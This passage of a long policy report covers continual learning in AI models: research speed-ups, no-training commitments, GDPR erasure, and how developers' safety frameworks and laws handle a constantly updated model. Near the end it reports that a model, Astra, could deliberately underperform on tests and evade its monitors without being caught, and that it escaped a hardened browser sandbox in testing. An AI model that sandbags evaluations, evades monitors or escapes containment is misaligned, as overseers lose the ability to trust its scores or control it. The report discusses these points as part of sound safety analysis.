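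Douglas's prediction fares better under the loose reading. Developers certainly release new versions often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to Last Week in AI (2026). But faster releases don't carry over what an earlier version learned on the job, such as how the freight company writes dates, so that has to be done mostly through memory.

Memory improved a good deal during the year. ChatGPT got better at keeping its notes up to date, and dots began learning from feedback. Practice on Epoch AI's board game gave leading models little or no measurable benefit in July but a clear benefit by October. The researcher Daniel Paleka has proposed a simple recipe for this approach: use a long context window, put useful feedback in the agent's instruction file, and move any section that grows too long into a skill file.

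In a sponsor's message accompanying his September episode, Patel says his team uses Grok Bot as a producer. When an editor posts a rough cut, the agent matches Patel's notes to moments in the transcript, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and picks out promising clips. Patel had found AI disappointing at choosing clips in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and Patel still employs human editors, but with the preferences file, the agent is doing part of the job he used as his test.

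That is real progress, but it falls short of "solved in a satisfying way". The gains from practice on the board game levelled off after a few games, and nobody has published a test showing that an agent keeps improving over months in a real job. The evidence also falls short of Mowshowitz's forecast that skills and context would clearly prove good enough. They are good enough for many tasks but haven't yet been shown to be good enough for most jobs.

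The result is less favorable under the prediction market's criteria. Much of the improvement in 2026 came from better models writing better notes, which looks more like the scaling that the market excludes than a new idea. The sleep method from Google's researchers is a new idea, but so far it exists only as research.

### How AI-accelerated research could bring the dates forward

Kokotajlo's date is earlier because he expects progress in algorithms to speed up once AI can write research code better than the best humans. An invention that people would intuitively expect in 2032 could then arrive years sooner. This could happen even if the AI can't learn on the job itself, as long as it helps researchers find a method.

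Some evidence now suggests that research is speeding up. In February, Amodei told Patel that coding models made Anthropic's overall work perhaps 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months before. By November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

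By a rough calculation, doubling the 2025 pace of research from November 2026 would move Patel's median date from the middle of 2032 to around the autumn of 2029. This assumes that his median, about seven years after June 2025, means seven years of research at the 2025 pace. Researchers had done about 1.4 years of it by November 2026, and the remaining 5.6 would take 2.8 years at double speed. To meet Kokotajlo's date of the end of 2028, they would need to work at about 2.6 times the 2025 pace. The calculation overstates the effect if Patel had already allowed for some acceleration, and it assumes that the whole field speeds up as much as Anthropic has.

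The speed-up also has limits, because making one part of the work faster leaves the other parts as they were. Amodei cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes this:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI did half the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole would go only 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98 times as fast. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made the same point to Patel in September. He said that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, since weak judgement and poor checking of its own work still hold things up.

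Research on continual learning may be especially hard to speed up because some of its tests take a long time. To find out whether an agent still improves in its sixth month at the freight company, a researcher has to wait six months or build a convincing simulation of the company.

AI can nevertheless do some of the research already. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) describes an experiment in which MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small open model directly, without using ordinary training to work out the changes. In the best case, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after Astra changed roughly 128,000 of its 800 million weights, or about 0.016%. Such a small edit probably released an ability the model already had more than it taught the model mathematics, and it didn't involve learning from a user's work.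 The experiment is still relevant to continual learning because an AI system was helping to develop a precise way of changing weights, which continual learning lacks.

Developers could also choose to go more slowly. In September, Amodei argued that they would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Competition discourages such delays, and continual learning could increase that pressure. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before its public release in June. If models learned mainly from use, a delay like that would give a competitor's model four months of experience that Anthropic's didn't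 have.

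## No-training commitments and privacy law

A model can learn on the job only from work that its developer has permission to use, and the largest AI developers have promised most business customers not to train on their work. These no-training commitments keep a customer's work out of the weights that all users share.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor promise

All four companies have different terms for individuals and organizations. The terms appear mainly in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. In the table, API means the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a model.

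| | Individuals | Businesses | API customers | How long the company keeps data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training unless the customer opts in | Its training page gives no period |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | No training by default | No training by default | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
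| Google | Trains while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | No training | No training on paid use | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
| Cursor | Trains if "Privacy Mode" is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams | A customer using another supplier's API key gets that supplier's terms | Model suppliers keep nothing in Privacy Mode, with some exceptions |

The no-training commitment in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* covers only projects with an active billing account. Google also told Workspace customers that nobody would review their Gemini chats or use them for training.

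Many of the exceptions involve feedback, which is some of the most useful material for learning. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends Google a complaint about an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of that user's chats and may keep them for three years. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train on anything a user explicitly reports to it, and to analyse material flagged for security review. Cursor can also use personal data to improve its features after removing whatever identifies the person.

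### Why the most valuable work is usually off limits

A business's requests often contain trade secrets, or information that the business has promised its clients to protect. The business may also worry about helping its competitors. If a shared model learned the freight company's best way of settling customs disputes, a rival could benefit without seeing the company's files.

Large customers can insist on protection because they provide most of the revenue and could switch suppliers. Suppliers also compete by offering it. Zed, which makes a rival code editor, promises in its contract that neither it nor its AI suppliers will train on customers' data unless the customer opts in.

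European law gives suppliers another reason not to train on customers' data. A supplier that handles personal data only on a business's instructions is a "processor", and the business remains responsible for how the data is used. If the supplier uses that data to train its own model for its own purposes, it becomes a "controller", which needs its own legal justification and has to answer to the people the data is about.

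As a result, shared models learn least from the customers whose work would be most useful for training. Patel's "hive mind" would need lessons from law firms, banks and hospitals, which are the organizations most likely to have a no-training contract.

Software is a partial exception, because many professional programmers use individual accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code on personal plans. In March 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) introduced a similar arrangement, in which individuals have to opt out of training and enterprise accounts are exempt. Work that a freelancer does on a personal account can therefore end up in a training set, while the same work done on a client's account would not. Defra, the British environment department, warns its staff about this in *Cursor*, telling them not to use the editor for government work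 without Privacy Mode.

A no-training commitment also depends on who holds the data. Cursor's policy lets it share personal data with affiliates, which now include SpaceX. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had found a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, a personal agent. An investigation isn't proof that any data was misused. But when Cursor addresses whether Privacy Mode stops xAI from training on Grok Bot data, in *Privacy and data*, it says that the bot has "its own data flows" and doesn't give a yes or no.

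### Anthropic's change of terms in August 2025

Anthropic used to have a stricter policy on consumers' data, training on their chats only if they had explicitly agreed (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). On 28 August 2025, the company announced that it would ask every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats. The change did not apply to business, government and education customers, or to anyone using the API, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

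Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button. A switch below it, in smaller print, allowed training and was already on, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. The deadline to choose was 28 September in early reports, but is 8 October in Anthropic's current announcement. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

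The change covered new chats and old ones that users reopened. For people who allowed training, Anthropic extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years. The company said the data would improve skills such as coding and make its systems better at detecting abuse. Long storage could also help with continual learning, because developers can mix old training data with new data only if they still have it.

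The journalist Connie Loizos called it a "massive update" and noted in *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025) that the company had not explained its motives beyond the announcement. Much of the criticism was about the pop-up. The change did give users a choice, as Anthropic said, and asking each person directly is better than quietly editing a policy. But many people will accept a preset switch under a large button without reading it. They can change their minds later, but only for future chats. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* points out that users can't withdraw data the company has already used.

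### Quiet changes and deleted models in the United States

In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. Anthropic's change wasn't quiet, and it applied to old chats only if someone reopened them, so the design of the pop-up would be easier to challenge. *Anthropic Privacy Update* observes that it is unclear how actively the FTC now enforces such warnings.

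The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as some of the photos. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

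A developer loses fairly little by deleting a narrow model like these. It could lose far more if ordered to delete a continually trained language model, because each checkpoint starts from the one before. If improperly obtained data enters training in March, every later version descends from a model trained on it. The developer could limit the damage by keeping older checkpoints and a record of what went into each update, but going back to a checkpoint from before March would still erase everything the model had learned since.

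### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company handles information about an identifiable person. Three of its rules matter most here.

Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Suppose a customer gives the freight company an address to receive a parcel. Using the address to plan tomorrow's deliveries is clearly compatible with that purpose, but training a model for thousands of other companies on it is much harder to justify, because the customer had no reason to expect it.

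The company also needs a legal basis for each use. Google's notice shows that several can apply to a single chat. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer a question, on "legitimate interests" to train its models, and on consent to run the Memory feature. This is slightly odd because people can withdraw consent at any time, yet Google relies on it for Memory, which is easy to undo, and not for training the shared weights, which is much harder to undo.

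To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to pass three tests, set out in Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*. The interest must be lawful and specific, the company must have no less intrusive way of achieving it, and the harm to the people concerned must not outweigh it. The second test could be hard for continual learning to meet. If a stored note would teach the assistant to put the day first in one customer's dates, the supplier can't easily argue that it had to change the shared weights for that customer's benefit. It would have to argue that other customers needed the lesson too.

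Finally, people can ask a company to erase their data in some circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data or when they have successfully objected to its use. Objections are much easier to respect before training than afterwards. Regulators therefore suggest offering an unconditional opt-out from the start, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*. A slow release cycle gives people time to opt out before training. If a model is updated every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, the data of someone who objects the next day may already have contributed to four or five new versions.

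In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered whether a trained model itself counts as personal data. It concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case whether a given model is (EDPB, 2024). To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could deliberately extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions.

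The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, if the developer makes such a model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use. If personal data remains in the model, another company that uses it is expected to check where it came from. In serious cases, regulators can order the developer to erase the model. A freight company choosing a supplier would therefore have some reason to ask how the supplier's model learns.

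### Where the EU's proposed changes stand

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these rules as part of a package called the digital omnibus. It proposed adding an article, 88c, to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act is already in force.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their minds about the article. They opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Similar language was back in a draft of 21 May, according to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026). On 21 October, the Council agreed on a version numbered Article 88bis.

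The two sides disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many companies already rely on legitimate interests for training and would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights. The Council also states that the right to object applies to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' interests would in practice always win, and that the supposed safeguards repeat existing duties.

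noyb is right that the right to object isn't new. But its claim that companies could do almost anything with the data seems too strong, because the Council's text still refers to the part of the GDPR that requires the weighing of interests. The likelier effect is that companies would no longer have to argue about whether training can ever be a legitimate interest, and regulators would concentrate on how they carry it out.

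None of this is law yet, so the present rules still apply. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, but its political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate a final text only after the Parliament settles its position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

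### One erasure request, three places to look

Suppose the freight company delivers to a small shop in Cologne owned by Ms Keller. In March, an employee tells the AI assistant that Ms Keller can't accept deliveries on Monday mornings because she has dialysis. In September she closes the shop and asks the company to erase her data. The company normally has a month to respond. It can keep the invoices that tax law requires, but it no longer needs to know about her dialysis, and health information gets extra protection under the GDPR.

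If the assistant keeps its lessons in a memory file, removing Keller's data might take the company an afternoon. It searches the notes, finds "Keller, Cologne: no Monday mornings (dialysis)", and deletes the line. It also has to remove the line from backups and older versions of the file, which is a drawback of the version history that makes written lessons easy to restore. A search for her name could miss a note about "the Cologne shop with the Monday problem". If the assistant has also learned to ask small shops about their opening hours, that rule can stay, because it no longer contains any information about her.

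**An adapter for one customer.** Now suppose the company trained an adapter on 3,000 of its documents, six of which mention Ms Keller. Nobody can identify which numbers in the adapter came from those six, but the company can delete the adapter and train a new one on the other 2,994 documents. In the meantime, the assistant can use the unchanged base model. Retraining is practical for one request, though a company that gets several a week would probably want to handle them in batches. The company also has to keep the other training documents so that it can repeat the training.

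**Shared weights.** Finally, suppose the company had opted in to training and its supplier used the conversation to update a model shared by all the supplier's customers. The supplier can delete the conversation and leave it out of future training, as Anthropic promises its consumers, but it is difficult to remove what the model has already learned from it.

#### Why a model memorizes details

Training makes a model more likely to predict each word of an example from the words before it. The model can learn a common pattern, such as deliveries arriving in the morning, from thousands of sentences without needing to memorize any one of them. But no general rule predicts that Ms Keller has dialysis on Mondays, so the model can reduce its error on that sentence only by storing the fact. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages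 from its training data, including people's names and phone numbers. Models memorize more when they are larger and when the same passage appears many times in their training data.

The supplier can't simply reverse the update that contained her data, because every later update started from weights that her data had already changed. A model with a single weight shows the problem. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the value in the example. Ms Keller's example has the value 1, and the next customer's has the value 2.

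- With both examples, the weight moves from 0 to 0.5, and then to 1.25.
- Without hers, it moves from 0 straight to 1.
- If the supplier takes the final 1.25 and subtracts the 0.5 that her example added, it gets 0.75.

The right answer is 1, so subtracting her update removes too much. Anyone can calculate the correction with one weight and two steps, but a large model has billions of weights and goes through thousands of steps, each combining many people's data.

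The reliable method is to return to a checkpoint from before March and repeat all the training since then without her conversation. With an update every five hours, six months of training is nearly 900 updates. If the model learns from users' reactions, even this wouldn't recreate the model that would have existed without her conversation, because later users were reacting to answers from a model that had already trained on it. A model that hadn't trained on it would have given some different answers and received different reactions.

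Cheaper methods leave more doubt about whether her details are gone. The supplier can train the model to make them less likely to appear, but this may damage related knowledge, and it is hard to prove that no cleverly worded question will bring them back. The supplier can also filter the model's output, which hides her details without removing them from the model.

Under the EDPB's criterion, whether the law requires more than this depends on whether anyone could realistically extract her data. A fact that appeared once among trillions of words probably can't be recovered, but the supplier would need tests to show that. The Council's proposal would make some cases easier. According to Cornelißen, a company that found sensitive data left over in its training material would have to delete it, but if deletion were technically impossible, the company could instead prevent the data from appearing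 in outputs or reaching other parties.

### Which kinds of learning are left?

Memory kept separately for each customer fits today's promises best, because it changes no weights and people can find and erase most of what it contains. But the customer gives up skills that nobody can write down and everything that other customers' assistants have learned. Memory also conflicts with the strictest privacy terms, under which the supplier agrees to retain nothing. The notes then have to be stored on the customer's own systems and sent again with each request.

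An adapter trained for one customer can hold some of those unwritten skills. OpenAI set a precedent for keeping such an adapter separate when it promised, in an older version of its *Data usage policies*, to use material submitted for fine-tuning only for that customer's model. A no-training commitment usually protects the customer from having its data used for others, so a business could accept an adapter without giving up that protection. But the business needs enough examples of its own, and has to pay to retrain the adapter after a new base model or an erasure request. Small firms may have too little data for this to be worthwhile.

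Customers would much more easily accept a supplier collecting only their reactions, such as a programmer's rejection of a suggestion, without the code, but this can't support the training that Cursor described. That training makes a particular response to particular code more or less likely, so it requires both the code and the response. The supplier could still use the reactions to find out which of two versions people prefer, or to notice that a model interrupts too often, so they are more useful for testing a model than for training it. Computing the update on the customer's own machines would keep the code there, but updates can reveal the text they were computed from, and what the model learned from the code would still end up in the shared weights.

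That leaves pools that customers join by choice. OpenAI already lets API customers share data this way. A pool is the only one of these options that offers the full benefit of learning across customers, and it also brings back the erasure problem. A supplier can reduce the risk with differential privacy, a method of adding random noise during training so that no single person's data matters much. For any set of possible results S, it guarantees that

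P(training with the person gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training without the person gives a result in S) + δ,

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, including Ms Keller's data could make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from that allowance. The cost is that the noise also hides lessons found in only a few people's data, such as how to settle a rare kind of customs dispute. Those are among the lessons a pool would be most useful for.

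Pools also appeal most to companies with little to teach the others. A company with ordinary methods could learn a lot by joining and would give away little, while the best company in its industry would be teaching its competitors. Suppliers could offer a discount to companies that join, but those with the most to teach would want the largest discount.

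## Developers' safety frameworks when the model keeps changing

Before retraining a model on customers' work, a developer needs their permission. It also has to fit the updates into its safety framework, its published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

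### When a changed model needs a new assessment

| | What calls for a new assessment | Who decides | Does use inside the company count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months", or sooner if a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has publicly analysed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Yes, if the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones |
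| OpenAI | "Any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address | An internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, and company leaders make the final decision on release | Yes, for agents that are a substantial advance |
| Google DeepMind | Signs of a dangerous level of ability at any point in "the model lifecycle" | An internal governance body | The wording is broad enough to include it |

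Anthropic's policy has no provision for a model that keeps learning after release. OpenAI's rules on what to test don't mention such a model, but they do cover "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and list "enabling finetuning" as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment. OpenAI would therefore assess the risk of letting customers train adapters, but not necessarily the risk of each adapter.

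OpenAI treated its dots, which learn through stored text, in a similar way. When it launched them, it added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that describes the dots as built on existing abilities. The framework's testing rules don't call for another assessment as each dot learns from its user.

The summary of *The Frontier Safety Framework* on Google DeepMind's website uses the word "lifecycle", which can include learning after release but doesn't specify how large a change requires a new test. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, Google can't deploy a model broadly until a governance body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

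All three companies rely heavily on their own judgement. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) make a stronger criticism in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

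### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

Anthropic's policy used to focus on assessing individual models. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept an October 2024 rule that a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. In February 2026, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports instead.

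Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on a chosen "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. In each report, Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It can analyse similar models together if it gives a reason for grouping them.

This suits a changing model better in some respects. The next report is due whether or not anyone thinks the model has changed enough to count as new, so the developer can't postpone it by splitting one big change into many small ones. Grouping also makes sense when there are hundreds of nearly identical versions. Each report must describe noteworthy changes in how Anthropic reduces risks, so readers can learn about a weakened safeguard even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

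Anthropic's current framework is worse in other respects. A regular Risk Report doesn't have to come before a release, so a new version could be in public use for months before a report covers it. A version that Anthropic releases and replaces between two coverage dates may never appear in a report. The old rule also counted accumulated post-training, which nearly describes continual learning. The current rule for extra analyses depends on Anthropic determining that a model is "significantly more capable", without quantifying that phrase.

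Anthropic's first policy required full assessments every three months, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round three days late. A model on a five-hour release cycle would have gone through 14 versions in those three days. Anthropic later lengthened the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

### What OpenAI's finding about Astra covers

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

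In early August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. Further tests took several weeks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In an assessment led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

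These results apply to the version of Astra that OpenAI tested, and an OpenAI model name can refer to more than one set of weights. On 6 August, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the July version in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month. OpenAI tested the August version separately and gave it the same ratings as the July one: High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement.

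OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a separate document for the October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Staff can write one for each monthly update, but a five-hour update cycle would produce 144 versions in 30 days.

As a model learns, a finding that it is dangerous remains useful, but a finding that it is below a threshold can go out of date with the next update. OpenAI applies its stricter internal safeguards to all models based on Astra, and if a later version turned out to be less capable, the company would only have been too cautious. But if GPT-5.6 Sol kept learning, OpenAI could no longer rely on August's tests to show that it was below High in self-improvement.

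Continual learning would also make it harder to separate the stages that OpenAI uses to organize its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during research, monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. A model that learns from customers' work does part of its training outside the sandbox. It is also always in development, so a rule that doesn't require safeguards until release would start too late for some of its risks.

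### What would the frameworks require of version 200?

If a developer released a new version every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, it would release roughly 440 to 880 versions between Risk Reports that are three to six months apart. Version 200 would arrive after about six weeks, before the next report was due even if reports were three months apart.

Under Anthropic's policy, version 200 would need its own analysis only if Anthropic determined that it was significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had publicly analysed. Otherwise, version 200 would probably never appear in a Risk Report, because it would be in use for only five hours. A version that did appear could be 144 versions out of date by publication, because Anthropic has 30 days after the coverage date to publish the report. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has another 30 days to publish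 an analysis after determining that the risks are significantly greater.

Under OpenAI's framework, version 200 is an "updated deployment". If it might plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, OpenAI has to run automated tests before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. Otherwise, the framework requires no new tests. Someone would have to decide nearly five times a day whether a new version needed tests. They would be more likely to decide that it didn't because, under a footnote in the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

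OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If each slightly better version counted as a more capable model, a developer releasing one every five hours would always qualify for this exemption, and the six-monthly check would never lead to an update.

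That can't be what OpenAI intended, and the document has other triggers. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the company promises a new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It gives the example of further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities. OpenAI also says it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't commit to running them each time.

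For Google, the answer depends partly on whether a safety case approved for version 1 still holds for version 200. The safety case could state how much the model can change before the case no longer applies, but someone would still have to measure the change.

### How small changes add up

Many updates can cross a threshold together even if each one is too small to notice. In this invented example, a developer uses a 400-question test of hacking ability and sets its threshold at 80%. The model starts at 60%, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. After n updates, its true score is

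60 + 0.1n,

so version 200 reaches the threshold.

Comparing each version with the one before wouldn't reveal this. With 400 independent questions, the difference between two versions' scores typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, some 30 times the real gain from one update. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points with reasonable confidence would take more than 1.5 million questions. Comparing each version with the original is much easier, because the total gain would stand out from chance after about 65 updates, or two weeks.

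Anthropic's wording handles gradual change correctly, because it compares a new model with those the company has already analysed publicly. OpenAI's main rule also works, because it refers to a fixed threshold. OpenAI's example of "unexpectedly significant increases" is less helpful, because it doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with and doesn't cover increases that everyone expects. The main weakness in both policies is that neither requires the company to measure a slowly changing model often enough to notice the change.

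The developer also has to start a full assessment before the model reaches the threshold. In the example, the score rises by 0.48 points a day. If an assessment takes three weeks, the model gains about 10 points in the meantime, so the developer would have to begin at 70%. In general,

margin needed = daily gain × days a full assessment takes.

Anthropic's first policy included a margin of this kind, but the company replaced it with more general requirements in 2024. It said that evaluation science couldn't yet support confident predictions about how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind (2025) uses what it calls early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which would help if the warning came early enough.

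Real progress is unlikely to be this steady. Cursor's larger improvements came with major versions, and any of these frameworks would be more likely to catch those improvements. Gradually crossing a threshold is most plausible in cybersecurity, because a model that gets better at fixing code may also get better at finding flaws in it.

### Could developers automate the tests?

Developers would probably reply that they can automate the tests, and that the number of versions doesn't matter because the thresholds concern a model's overall capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework already calls for automated tests that suit more frequent releases, with periodic "deep dives" to check that the tests still work. Cursor ran automatic tests before it released each Composer checkpoint.

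Automated testing is a good answer to accumulation. The threshold in the example doesn't move, so even one test a day would show the score approaching it. Such testing would also be much more reliable than waiting for someone to suspect that the model had changed.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each harmless version has a 5% chance of failing by accident, testing 880 of them over six months would produce about 44 false alarms. OpenAI's deep dives can include laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, so OpenAI couldn't run one after every alarm. A developer could reduce the number of false alarms by averaging the scores of several versions or repeating a failed test. Both methods take time, so it would have to keep using the previous checkpoint in the meantime.

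Unforeseen behaviour is harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A model that keeps learning could go on developing behaviour that its tests weren't designed to find.

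An automated score can also be wrong because the model deliberately does badly on the test. Under adversarial conditions, when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being caught. Astra was generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety restrictions, but if later training made a model more likely to hide its abilities, a low score would become weaker evidence that it was safe.

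The argument about overall capability is less convincing because risk also depends on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users often dislike refusals, so a training loop that rewards responses users accept could gradually make refusals rarer. If each update lowered Astra's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, after 200 updates it would refuse only 71.5% of those requests, even if its hacking ability hadn't changed.

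Safety scores already move in both directions between releases. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 85.2% for the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 96.7% for the June version. It then fell to 90.1% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't see a similar increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, so the test may explain part of the drop. These conversations also fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

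For the risks the framework does cover, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. With a new version every five hours, OpenAI would find that evidence in time only if it tested refusals as often as abilities.

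## Laws that attach duties to a model's release

OpenAI's promise to reassess a model when something undermines its safety case closely follows a European code of practice. Laws now require some of what developers' safety frameworks contain. Most AI laws identify what they regulate by the computing power used to train a model or by a system's purpose. They also need a rule for deciding when a model or system has changed so much that an old report or approval no longer covers it.

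| | What it covers | What change brings new duties | Who judges the change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Very large models, with the strictest duties from 10²⁵ training operations | One that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | The developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring, and safety parts of some products | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider |
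| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "substantially modified" version | The developer, by criteria it publishes |
| US medical-device law | Software with a medical purpose | A significant change outside the plan the regulator authorized | The maker |

### Europe's model reports

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and all later training by the developer counts as part of the same model. A developer could therefore update a model every five hours for a year without legally creating a new one. The duties continue throughout, which suits continual learning better than a rule that applies once at release.

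The code of practice sets out how to meet those duties. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, a signatory writes a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further post-training, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were misleading.

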